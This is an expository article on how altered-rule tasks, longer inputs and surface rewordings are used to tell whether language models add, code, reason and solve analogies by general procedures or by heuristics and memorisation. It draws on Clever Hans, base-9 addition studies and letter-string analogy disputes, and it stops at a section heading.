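# Altered-rule tasks, length tests and surface perturbations as evidence of algorithmic or heuristic competence

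## Algorithms, heuristics and why a test score does not tell them apart

Altered-rule tasks, length tests and surface perturbations are used to study how a system gets its answers, rather than how many it gets right. Psychologists have long used similar methods on people and animals, and AI researchers now use them on neural networks, especially large language models. An altered-rule task changes one of a problem's conventions, for example by moving addition from base 10 to base 9. A length test uses problems longer than those the system has practised on. A surface perturbation changes names, wording or order without changing the method of solution. Experimenters compare scores on the changed and ordinary problems, and treat the pattern of success and failure as evidence about the procedure behind the answers.

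A general procedure, or algorithm, is a fixed sequence of steps that gives the right answer for every input of a task, whatever its size or content. Column addition is one, since it works for numbers of any length. A heuristic is a narrow rule that gives a right or nearly right answer on some inputs and fails on others, such as the rule that two numbers in the fifties add up to about 110. A stored answer is a result the system keeps with the question and looks up, as most adults do with 7 × 8. The internal route is the computation by which a system gets from input to answer. It can mix all of these. For example, a person who adds in columns still recalls 6 + 7 from memory.

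The word "every" in the definition of a general procedure needs care, because no physical system can run a procedure on infinitely many inputs. *How many multiplications can we do?*, a philosophical paper on what it is to know a rule, argues that people's actual abilities, such as the ability to multiply, are not infinite in any plausible sense, so the rule's unlimited reach cannot come from an unlimited ability. A tired clerk who gets a two-hundred-digit sum wrong may still know the column method.

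### Competence and performance

Linguistics has a standard pair of terms for the clerk's situation. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of the language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, unaffected by memory limits, distraction and slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so the linguist has to infer from it the rules that the speaker has mastered. In one of Chomsky's examples, the rules of English allow "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", but speakers tend to avoid it for reasons outside grammar, such as memory and style. Chomsky also held that speakers' reports about their own competence may be wrong, so asking a person which rules he follows does not settle the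 question.

Because "knowledge" is an awkward word to use of a machine, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success on a task under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely the system's behaviour matches that standard. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail from nerves despite knowing the material. On this account, a system can be competent without working as people do. A general algorithm would make it competent at addition even if no human adds that way, but a giant table of memorised sums would not, because the table is useless for any sum outside it.

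Psychologists who study people use the distinction to question both good and bad scores. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models use it almost only to question good ones, and seldom ask whether a bad score might hide a real capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not prove its absence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which examines arguments against attributing mental states to language models, adds that a failure shows a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with having the capacity. That seems right, but it makes a system easy to defend, since almost any failure has some possible excuse. An excuse is worth taking seriously when it implies a further prediction, for instance that the failure will disappear once the student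 has pen and paper.

### Language models and familiar questions

A language model is a computer program, now nearly always a large neural network, that has learned to predict how a text continues. Its training data, the texts it learned from, are typically a vast collection of web pages, books and program code. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or numbers, so the model does not receive it letter by letter. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

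Tokenization affects how test results should be interpreted. *Deflating Deflationism* gives the example of the word "strawberry", which may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". If the model then fails on a question about the word's letters, the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Similarly, in Llama3-8B, which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the model does not receive the 3 and the 6 of 36 as separate digits that it could line up in columns.

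A model's score can also depend on how the question is asked. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested in two ways whether models were sensitive to subject-verb agreement. They asked the model which of two sentences was better English, and they compared the probabilities it gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often did better on the probability comparison. Judging sentences on request was an auxiliary demand here, meaning a skill that the test requires but is not meant to measure.

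A model that answers immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation before the first token of its answer. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, each step becomes part of the text it works from. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results that Transformers, the usual design for these models, cannot solve many sequential problems without a chain of thought. Reasoning models, such as the early examples o1 from OpenAI and R1 from DeepSeek, have had further training to write out long working before they answer. The same model can fail a problem when the tester allows only short working and solve it when the tester allows more, so a score describes a model under particular test conditions.

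GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to 100 per cent on two-digit addition, according to its developers. A model with such a score may contain a general procedure for adding, rely on many narrow rules that together happen to cover two-digit numbers, or have memorised most of these sums from its training data. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, point out that web text can contain the questions researchers later use to test a model, and that larger models are better able to memorise them. They also cite work by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that models calculate significantly better with numbers that occur often in the training data, which is hard to explain if the models rely only on a general procedure. Wu and colleagues conclude that success on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to compare models, is not sufficient evidence of a fully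 general capacity. Researchers who have traced the computation inside models also disagree about addition. Nikankin and colleagues report a "bag of heuristics", while Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report an algorithm.

### Four ways to add 36 and 57

The difficulty is easier to see in simple programs than in language models, because we can inspect how simple programs reach their answers. For example, four programs could all answer 93 when given 36 + 57.

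The lookup table has 8,100 entries, one for each pair of numbers from 10 to 99. Given 36 and 57, it finds their entry and prints the stored answer without doing any arithmetic.

The rule-of-thumb solver combines two heuristics. One places the sum between 88 and 97 when the first number is between 34 and 38 and the second is between 54 and 59. The other gives 3 as the last digit of the sum when the two numbers end in 6 and 7. Together they give 93, the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 3. About 300 range rules and 100 last-digit rules of this kind are enough to get every sum of two two-digit numbers right.

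The base-ten column adder works from right to left. It adds 6 and 7 and gets thirteen. Since thirteen is at least ten, it subtracts ten, writes 3 and carries 1. It then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1, gets nine, and writes 9. Ten is a fixed constant in this program.

The any-base column adder follows the same steps as the other adder but uses a setting, *b*, in place of the constant ten. If a column's total is less than *b*, it writes the total; otherwise it subtracts *b*, writes the remainder and carries 1. With *b* = 10, it adds 36 and 57 to get 93. With *b* = 9, the right-hand column comes to thirteen, so it writes 4 and carries 1. The next column comes to nine, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again, and the answer is 104. Converting to base ten confirms this. In base 9, 36 is 3 × 9 + 6 = 33 and 57 is 5 × 9 + 7 = 52, and their sum is 85, or 1 × 81 + 0 × 9 + 4.

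| Solver | 36 + 57 in base 10 | 36 + 57 in base 9 (correct: 104) | 3,648 + 5,721 (correct: 9,369) | "thirty-six plus fifty-seven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 93 | 93, wrong | no entry | 93 if another program turns the words into digits; otherwise nothing |
| Rule-of-thumb solver | 93 | 93, wrong | last digit 9, nothing more | as above |
| Base-ten column adder | 93 | 93, wrong | 9,369 | as above |
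| Any-base column adder | 93 | 104 | 9,369 | as above |

All four programs score 8,100 out of 8,100 on ordinary two-digit sums, so the score gives no reason to prefer one route to another, and more questions of the same kind would not help. Evidence has to come from inputs on which the routes give different answers or, when a solver is incomplete, from its errors. A lookup table missing one entry gets one sum wrong, while a rule-of-thumb solver missing its rule for numbers ending in 6 and 7 gets 81 sums wrong, all with those endings. Two solvers with similar total scores can therefore have quite different patterns of mistakes.

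A test on four-digit numbers separates the column adders from the other two programs. A programmer could extend the table to cover all four-digit sums, but that would take 81 million entries, while neither column adder needs any change.

The base-9 sum is the more instructive case, because the base-ten column adder fails it. Under the default condition, meaning the task's usual rules, the numbers are in base 10. The adder is a correct algorithm for that condition: it adds numbers of any length without error and uses no rule of thumb. On the base-9 sum it returns 93, which is not a possible numeral in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. It fails because the base is fixed in the program rather than adjustable. An experimenter who took the failure as proof of heuristics or stored answers would be wrong about this solver, although right about the two above it in the table.

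The any-base adder still returns 93 if nobody changes *b* from 10 to 9. From that answer alone, an observer could not tell whether the adder lacks the setting or never received the instruction to change it.

Success on the changed rule can also mislead. The sum 23 + 45 is 68 in both base 10 and base 9, because neither column reaches nine. About 24 per cent of pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers have this property, so the base-ten adder would get that share of a random test of such sums right while ignoring the base.

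Putting the sum into words does not distinguish the four routes. Each needs another program to turn "thirty-six" into 36, and with that program all four answer 93. The rewording therefore tests how well the system reads the question, and a lookup table with a good reader would outperform an any-base adder with a bad one. Each kind of change can reveal some differences between routes but not others, and philosophers have argued that behaviour can never fully determine which route a system uses.

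### Clever Hans

The horse Clever Hans is the best-known early example of a changed test revealing how good scores were produced. In the first years of the twentieth century Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans, who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and seemed able to read and spell. A commission of thirteen people examined the horse in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then altered the conditions, as he describes in *Clever Hans*. He and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that nobody present knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right, but 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated them knowing the result. Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner and 89 per cent of 56 right when he could, so discomfort from the blinders could not explain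 the failures. An earlier trial with smaller blinders had been far less clear. In 39 of its 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he got 72 per cent of those right. Von Osten counted such doubtful cases as tests without sight, which made it appear that Hans needed no visual signal. Pfungst finally found the cue by watching von Osten. The questioner unknowingly bent forward a little after posing the problem, which prompted Hans to start tapping, and jerked his head slightly upward at the correct number, which stopped the tapping.

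## Changing the rules of a familiar task

Pfungst changed what Hans could see and what the people around him knew but kept the sums the same, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the rules of the tasks. They took tasks on which language models already scored well, altered one convention behind each, described the new convention in the prompt and compared scores on the two versions. Their leading example is addition in base 9. Ten other tasks cover program code, grammar, logic, directions in a room, drawing, music, chess and a card game. Researchers call these variants counterfactual tasks.

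Asking more questions of the same kind is a poor way to test whether a language model's learning carries over, because web text may already contain those questions. Changing the rule avoids part of that problem, since a memorized answer to a base-10 sum doesn't help in base 9.

### Tasks and worlds

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function *f* whose correct output depends on an input *x* and a "world" *w*, the conditions under which the task is done. If *f* is addition and *x* is the pair 36 and 57, the output is 93 when *w* is base 10 and 104 when *w* is base 9. The default world is the set of conditions that apply in most written examples of the task. An altered world only has to be less common than the default, so it may be familiar and may appear in the training data.

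The prompt describes the task, the input and the world. The experimenters test many inputs in each world and compare the model's answers with the correct ones for that world. The default-variant gap is accuracy under the usual rules minus accuracy under the altered ones. A model that adds by a general, transferable procedure should score about the same in both worlds. Wu and colleagues therefore take a large gap as evidence that a model's procedure is tailored to the default, provided the task is about equally hard in both worlds.

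A low score in the altered world could also mean that the model did not understand the new rule. The control for this was a comprehension check, a much simpler question that has a different answer in each world. For base 9, the question was which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10. The check used 200 numbers, half ending in the base's highest digit and half in 0. The second half tests whether the model carries when it should not, since 21 follows 20 in both bases.

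A solver that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would still score 50 per cent on this check, getting all the numbers ending in 0 right and all those ending in 8 wrong. On the base-9 check, GPT-4 scored 90 per cent, GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, 77, Google's PaLM-2 53.5 and Anthropic's Claude 47.5. PaLM-2 and Claude showed no real sign of having understood which base to use, so their near-zero scores on base-9 addition are little evidence of how they add. Wu and colleagues accept that a low check score makes the comparison harder to interpret, but they still regard a fall from near-perfect to near-zero as strong evidence of dependence on the default.

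### What GPT-4 scored

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 when prompted to think step by step. The scores are not a guide to current models.

| Task and altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check, altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 8 | 98.2 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| Two-digit addition, base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Two-digit addition, base 11 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
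| Two-digit addition, base 16 | 98.2 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
| Predicting a program's output, positions counted from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Logic problems, false premises | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Guitar chords, lowest string tuned to D | 42.5 | 25.8 | 100.0 |
| Guitar chords, two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0 | 100.0 |

For addition, Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 sums in each base and left out any whose answer would look the same in base 10, such as 23 + 45 in base 9. A solver that ignored the base would therefore score zero. GPT-4 scored 60.2 per cent in base 8 when asked to write out its steps and 82.3 per cent when not asked. Without that instruction, it scored 23.4 per cent in base 9. Wu and colleagues suggest that asking for steps sometimes lowers scores because it may lead a model to treat an easy task as a hard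 one, or because the model may have memorised answers without having a way to derive them.

The programming variant uses ThonPy, an invented language that matches Python except that it counts positions in lists and strings from 1 instead of 0. Position 4 of "qrstu" is therefore "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. The comprehension check used questions of about this difficulty, while the main questions involved whole functions. One function adds up the even numbers at odd positions in a list. Given the list 4, 88, it returns 88 in Python, where 88 is at position 1, and 4 in ThonPy, where 4 is at position 1. Subtracting one from every position does not always translate ThonPy into Python correctly, because dictionary lookups and negative positions keep their Python meaning. The researchers scored only the 113 test cases on which the two languages give different outputs.

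GPT-4 also had to write new programs. On the 53 problems where the change of indexing matters, its first attempt passed the tests 82.5 per cent of the time in Python and 40.5 per cent in ThonPy. With ten attempts at each problem, the chance that at least one passed was 93.3 per cent in Python and 64.9 per cent in ThonPy. The gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 28, so for some problems GPT-4 could write a correct ThonPy program but did not do so reliably. The score from a single attempt therefore understated the model's competence.

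In the chess task, the model had to judge whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal. The variant swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. White's king's knight then starts on f1 instead of g1, so its first move can be to e3 or g3 but no longer to f3. GPT-4 named the new starting squares perfectly but scored only 53.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Of the 400 openings, 200 were legal only on the ordinary board and 200 only on the altered one, so a model that consistently judged by the ordinary board would have got every answer wrong. GPT-4 was not doing that. It may have been guessing, or it may have applied the new set-up to about half the openings and the old one to the rest, since either would give a score near 50 per cent.

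In the logic problems, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from some premises. For example, "All corgis are reptiles" and "All reptiles are plants" imply that all corgis are plants. The prompt told the model to use no other knowledge. One of the researchers rewrote 81 ordinary problems to make their premises false. The researchers had selected problems in which GPT-4 believed all the original premises and its belief about the conclusion matched the correct answer. A model could therefore get the originals right by judging the conclusion without using the premises, so GPT-4's score of 98.8 per cent on them is weak evidence of deduction. Its score fell to 82.7 per cent on the rewritten problems, a smaller drop than one would expect if it had relied on belief alone.

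The same pattern appeared in problems that had not been rewritten. Using 1,204 problems from the original collection, Wu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used a language model's beliefs to predict whether its answer would be right. All the language models tended to do better when they believed more of the premises, and when the correct answer agreed with their opinion of the conclusion. Beliefs should not predict the accuracy of a system that only performs deduction.

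For the guitar task, the model had to give the finger positions for 120 chords. In the comprehension check, GPT-4 correctly identified the notes each string produces when open and at the first two frets for every tuning. It got fewer than half of the chords right even with standard tuning, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Standard and altered tunings may also require different kinds of work. A guitarist can recall the finger shape of a C major chord as a single item, but after retuning two strings he has to work out the notes on each string and build the chord from them. A drop in accuracy after retuning can mean that the model has stored the usual answers and can also construct chords, but not reliably.

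### A correct procedure with a large gap

On these sums the base-ten column adder would score 100 per cent in base 10 and zero in every other base. If a programmer added a separate routine that counts correctly in any base, the program would also pass the comprehension check. It would then have a perfect check score and the largest possible gap in accuracy between base 10 and other bases, even though its base-10 addition is a general procedure.

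A large gap is therefore evidence that a solver depends on the usual rule, but it doesn't show how the solver gets its answers under that rule. Wu and colleagues mostly stay within this limit, concluding that the models rely at least in part on behaviour specific to the default conditions. They go beyond it when they refer to "narrow, non-transferable procedures", because a procedure can fail to transfer to base 9 without being narrow within base 10.

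GPT-4 scored 38.6 per cent in base 9, so it did not simply ignore the base. It may have had a procedure that works in any base and made frequent slips, or it may have switched between base 9 and base 10 from one sum to the next. It may also have converted the numbers to base 10, added them and converted the result back. It would then have been adding in the familiar base, but it could have gone wrong at any of the three conversions. Its wrong answers would help to tell these possibilities apart. For 36 + 57, an answer of 93 would suggest that it had gone back to base 10, while 103 or 114 would suggest a slip in a base-9 calculation.

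### Common rules, longer sums and worked examples

Some altered rules reduced accuracy less than others. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. On the guitar task, GPT-4 did best among the altered tunings with drop-D, a popular tuning that changes only the lowest string. Its accuracy on the other tunings generally fell the further they were from standard. Wu and colleagues interpret the advantage of common conditions as an effect like memorisation. But frequent practice with a base could equally give a model a better procedure for it, so the finding shows that exposure matters but not what the model gained from it.

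Experimenters can also be mistaken about which rule is the usual one. In the room task, the model gives coordinates for objects described as being to the north, south, east or west. By default, *y* increased downwards, as in most image-processing software, but in some plotting libraries it increases upwards. PaLM-2 placed all the objects correctly in 84 per cent of rooms under the default, and in 95 per cent after the experimenters swapped north and south. GPT-4's score fell from 98 per cent to 71 after the same swap. It had the best default score of the four models and the largest falls, including one to 9 per cent when the experimenters rotated the directions by 180 degrees. The companies had not published their training data, so the experimenters could only guess which convention each model had seen most.

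GPT-4's accuracy fell more in bases 9 and 16 than in base 10 as the numbers got longer. Between two-digit and four-digit numbers, it dropped from 98.2 to 83.4 per cent in base 10, from 38.6 to 14.6 in base 9 and from 74.0 to 9.1 in base 16. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation, since a stored answer is no harder to retrieve when the sum is longer. One difficulty with this explanation is that a model is unlikely to have stored most of the 81 million four-digit sums.

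A procedure that made fewer errors per column would also lose accuracy more slowly as numbers get longer. If each column has the same chance of being right, doubling the number of columns squares the accuracy. In base 9, squaring the two-digit accuracy of 38.6 per cent gives 14.9, almost exactly GPT-4's four-digit score. In base 10 the same calculation predicts 96.4 per cent, well above the actual 83.4, and in base 16 accuracy fell far more steeply than predicted. A constant error rate per column therefore does not explain the results in every base. Still, a more reliable procedure should also produce a slower decline in base 10, so that decline is not distinctive evidence of stored answers.

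Worked examples helped considerably. Each one spelled out an addition in the relevant base, column by column, including the carry. These are GPT-4's scores on two-digit sums as the number of examples in the prompt increased:

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
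| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

In base 8, one example nearly closed the gap and sixteen closed it. In bases 9, 11 and 16, a gap of 11 to 13 points remained even with sixteen examples. A single example made performance worse in bases 11 and 16, which Wu and colleagues suspect is because those bases use letters as digits. They also report that the gains were levelling off towards sixteen examples. This is true of base 9, where performance rose by less than three points between eight and sixteen examples, but in base 11 it rose by more than seven.

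The examples changed the prompt but not the model's parameters. A model whose score rises from 39 to 88 per cent this way already had most of what it needed to follow a base-9 procedure, so the first score was a poor measure of its competence. Doing column addition correctly on new numbers is a large part of carrying out the procedure, even if the examples supplied that procedure and the model only had to copy its form.

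Wu and colleagues expect that people would also do worse under altered rules if they had little time, but not necessarily if they could think and revise. They base this hypothesis on cognitive science research, not on a test of people on these tasks. They acknowledge that their models may also have had too little opportunity to work through the tasks, but reply that a sizeable gap remained even when the models were given sixteen examples.

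Default and altered scores were also correlated. GPT-4 tended to do better under altered tunings on the kinds of chord it got right under the standard one, and for most tasks the models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that some skill carries over, that ordinary benchmarks keep some of their value, and that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. The correlation fits that view, but it would also appear if models solved the altered task by way of the usual one. For example, a model that adds in base 9 by converting to base 10 will do badly in base 9 if it is bad at base-10 addition. Shared demands, such as reading the question correctly, would also produce a correlation.

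### Equal difficulty and unseen rules

The inference from a gap depends on the two versions being equally hard, and Wu and colleagues concede that this may be impossible to arrange. There may not even be an objective measure of difficulty. Base 11 has one more digit to handle than base 10, and sums in base 9 are on average slightly longer. They discuss the problem most fully for a task in which the model names a note of a well-known tune, such as the fifth note of "Happy Birthday", in an unusual key. A musician might remember the tune as a pattern of steps in a scale and apply it directly to any key. But musicians often recall the note in the familiar key and then transpose it, which makes the altered task the original task plus one more step. Wu and colleagues reply that needing to go through the familiar key may itself be a sign of overfitting to it. That is reasonable, but needing the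 extra step is a much milder fault than being unable to transpose.

The extra demand is easier to identify in their version of the card game SET. Each card has a number, a colour, a shape and a shading, and three cards form a set if they are all alike or all different in each respect. The model sees two cards of a set and has to pick the third from a board of twelve. Under the usual rule, the two cards determine the third. The altered rule requires exactly two of the three numbers to match. If the first two cards show 1 and 2, the third may show either 1 or 2, so two different cards would complete the set and the solver has to find out which of them is on the board. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 100 per cent under the usual rule to 61 per cent under the altered one. Some of that fall may come from this additional search rather than from reliance on the usual rule. Researchers have similarly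 disagreed about whether letter puzzles that use a permuted alphabet involve hidden extra work.

Other features of the tests make the gap too small. Programmers routinely use base 16, MATLAB and R count from 1, and the swapped chess position occurs in a real variant of the game, so models may have been trained on the altered rules. Some alterations also allow a shortcut. If a logic problem about dogs becomes one about headphones, a model could turn "headphones" back into "dogs" and solve the familiar problem without reasoning from a false premise. The alteration is then close to the renaming that researchers have tried on planning problems. Wu and colleagues suspect that this helps explain the fairly high scores on altered logic. In the drawing task, which asked for an object upside down or on its side, they forbade the program commands that rotate a finished picture, to block a similar shortcut.

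A wrong answer on the comprehension check may come from weak programming rather than a misunderstood rule, because even the simple ThonPy questions require a model to work out what a line of code does. The researchers had no formal test of whether a check question was simple enough, so they relied on intuition. They also grant that they could never rule out the possibility that a better prompt would close the gap.

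Wu and colleagues reject the objection that their result is trivial because a model naturally does best on what it has seen most. They argue that a learner with a proper concept of addition would use it in any base, much as physicists apply their mathematics to universes unlike ours. The frequency of base 10 explains the model's dependence on it but does not remove that dependence. The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its existence, because unequal difficulty inflates it and prior exposure to the altered rule reduces it, both by unknown amounts.

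### Altered rules after 2023

Later models have had types of training that GPT-4 of March 2023 did not, so its scores cannot show whether they depend on usual rules in the same way. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to mathematics problems. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote problems from a standard mathematics collection so that each stated a false rule and required its use. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for the larger version and from 64.2 to 36.0 for the smaller.

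In their worked failures, the model applied the usual rule instead of the altered one. One problem changed the rule for counting divisors so that the prime exponents, each increased by one, are added instead of multiplied. For 12, which is 2² × 3, the new rule gives 3 + 2 = 5, but the model multiplied and answered 6. Another defined average speed as time divided by distance, so a car covering 120 km in 2 hours has a speed of 1/60, but the model answered 60.

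Chen and colleagues' claim that such behaviour is definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of deducing is too strong, because their design has no comprehension check. A reader might well suspect a misprint in the speed problem, and the model's answer is as consistent with that reading as with recitation. The answer key even keeps the unit km/h, although time divided by distance gives hours per kilometre. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93 per cent unambiguous and 95 per cent solvable, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain a fall of more than 30 points. However, neither criterion covered whether Gemini's own solutions were right. The altered set was also built from only a subset of the ordinary problems, so the two scores do not compare the same questions.

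The experiment is even weaker as evidence about reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report how the trained models did on the altered problems but not how the same models did on them before that training, so the drop in performance could have been as large or larger before it.

*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-5, o4-mini and five other models on the changed-base sums. It recasts each sum as a cause-and-effect problem in which the number base changes, and gives the models a correct diagram of which quantities depend on which. On the changed outcome, GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100, o4-mini 80.9 and Llama 4 Scout, the weakest, 52.4. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and surplus items, so they are not directly comparable with the 2023 percentages of correct sums. The main comparison also gives no scores for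 the same sums in base 10, which are needed to measure the gap between the default task and the variant. The strongest newer models were well short of perfect on this version of the task, but the results don't show how much of the shortfall was due to the base.

### "What if" questions about cause and effect

The word "counterfactual" covers two quite different kinds of test, and Yang and colleagues place both in one framework. In one of their examples, a student who had no tutoring studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam, and the task is to work out what would have happened with tutoring. In the example, study time rises to nine hours and the score to 85. Reaching that answer requires knowing or assuming how tutoring affects study time and how study time affects marks. The other kind of test, such as adding 36 and 57 in base 9, requires no such assumptions because the stated rule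 fixes the answer.

The contrast is sharper with open questions, which have no single correct answer to check. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 of them to six models in *The Illusion of What If*. One asked what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. A good answer might describe a slower spread of mobile internet, other portable devices, or different habits of meeting people. GPT-5.4 extracted the causal claims from each answer, judged whether the text supported them, and marked the answer against a list of requirements written for that question. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100.

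The two kinds of test share one failure, in which the model returns to familiar assumptions. Wang and colleagues find answers that drift away from the premise, as when an answer about a world without smartphones slips back into assuming that people have them. This resembles adding in base 10 after an instruction to use base 9. But a model can lose marks in ways that have no counterpart in base-9 addition, such as knowing too little about the history of telephones or leaving out a step between a cause and its effect. The smartphone question also has no ordinary version, with the same method of solution and a known answer, to compare scores against. A score of 64.62 therefore does not show whether a model has a general procedure that it fails to transfer.

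## Hidden difficulty in altered-rule tests: the dispute over letter-string analogies

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees a change to one row of letters and must make the same change to another. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l should become i j k m. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, devised these puzzles because they need almost no knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet. Since language models began to solve them, researchers have disagreed about whether reshuffling the alphabet changes only the rule or also adds work unrelated to analogy.

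In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave the puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better overall, and the psychologists concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy without training on the task. Their puzzles involved six kinds of change. Four require the solver to come up with a new letter: the next one in a sequence, the successor of the last letter, the predecessor of the first, or a replacement for a letter that is out of place. The other two only require removing a repeated letter or putting jumbled letters in order.

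### Reshuffling the alphabet

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that websites discuss such puzzles, so GPT-3 might have met them in training. They printed a new alphabet, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, above each puzzle and lengthened the step from one letter to two. Under this alphabet x y l k becomes x y l b, because b is two places after k, and t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3 answered 50 puzzles of each kind. It got fewer than one in ten right on the four kinds that require a new letter, but stayed near its earlier level on removing and sorting letters. The 121 students did about as well as people do on the ordinary puzzles. Webb had seen the GPT-3 results beforehand and expected the altered puzzles to be much harder for people too.

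Hodel and West's comprehension check was weak. It used complete puzzles with the new alphabet and steps of one, not simpler questions about the alphabet, and they accepted accuracy of 30 per cent of the original level as a sign that GPT-3 could handle the change. GPT-3 fell below that threshold on predecessor puzzles.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, making seven alphabets for each number of moved letters. They also made alphabets of 10 or 15 non-letter symbols in a stated order. For the simplest puzzles, they wrote 420 problems for each number of moved letters, another 420 in the ordinary alphabet and 40 with symbols. Every prompt printed the alphabet, even the ordinary one, so the altered puzzles had no extra instruction that the ordinary ones lacked.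 They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as well as 263 people, who answered 14 puzzles each.

The comprehension check asked for the letter after or before a given one. Where letters had moved, GPT-4 scored 100 per cent on the next letter and 97 per cent on the previous one, and it made no errors with symbols. GPT-3.5 scored 95 and 75 per cent on moved letters. GPT-3 scored 82 per cent on the next letter, but it was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell tested the previous one.

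On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while all three models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did worst with symbols. Harder puzzles had up to three complications, such as doubled letters, a reversed target or numbers in place of letters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, so it compares people with models but does not show the gap in accuracy between the ordinary and altered alphabets.

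| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

People's scores halved with a single complication. They also fell sharply when a puzzle combined one complication with a symbol alphabet, so a model's failure on that variant is weak evidence that it depends on the usual alphabet. GPT-3's score for one complication looks close to the human score partly because it excludes these symbol puzzles. With three complications, neither people's nor models' scores changed much from one alphabet to another, but this does not show robustness, because a solver that gets only a fifth of the ordinary puzzles right cannot score much lower.

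### A variant that changed nothing

Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle that Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented, the digit matrix. It is a three-by-three grid with one empty cell. If the rows are 2 5 6, then 5 6 2, then 6 2 and a blank, the answer is 5, because each row contains the same three digits. One variant put the blank in a random cell instead of always at the bottom right. Another replaced the digits with symbols. A new group of 301 people answered ten matrices each. These are the percentages correct:

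| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Replacing digits with symbols in the matrix puzzles made almost no difference to people or models. In the letter puzzles, symbols had hurt the models most, so unfamiliar characters can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is the need to follow an unfamiliar order. Lewis and Mitchell left out of the symbol version the matrices in which digits rise or fall along a row, because symbols have no natural order. The remaining matrices only require the solver to see which symbols recur or combine, while the letter puzzles require the solver to follow an order it has just been given.

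GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when the blank was moved, although it correctly named the blank's position in all nine cases on a very easy matrix. GPT-3.5 did so in six of the nine. A model can answer by continuing the text when the blank comes last, but when it comes earlier the model has to work out a cell from the entries on both sides of it. That may be an extra demand for models, though evidently it was not for people.

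### The counting reply

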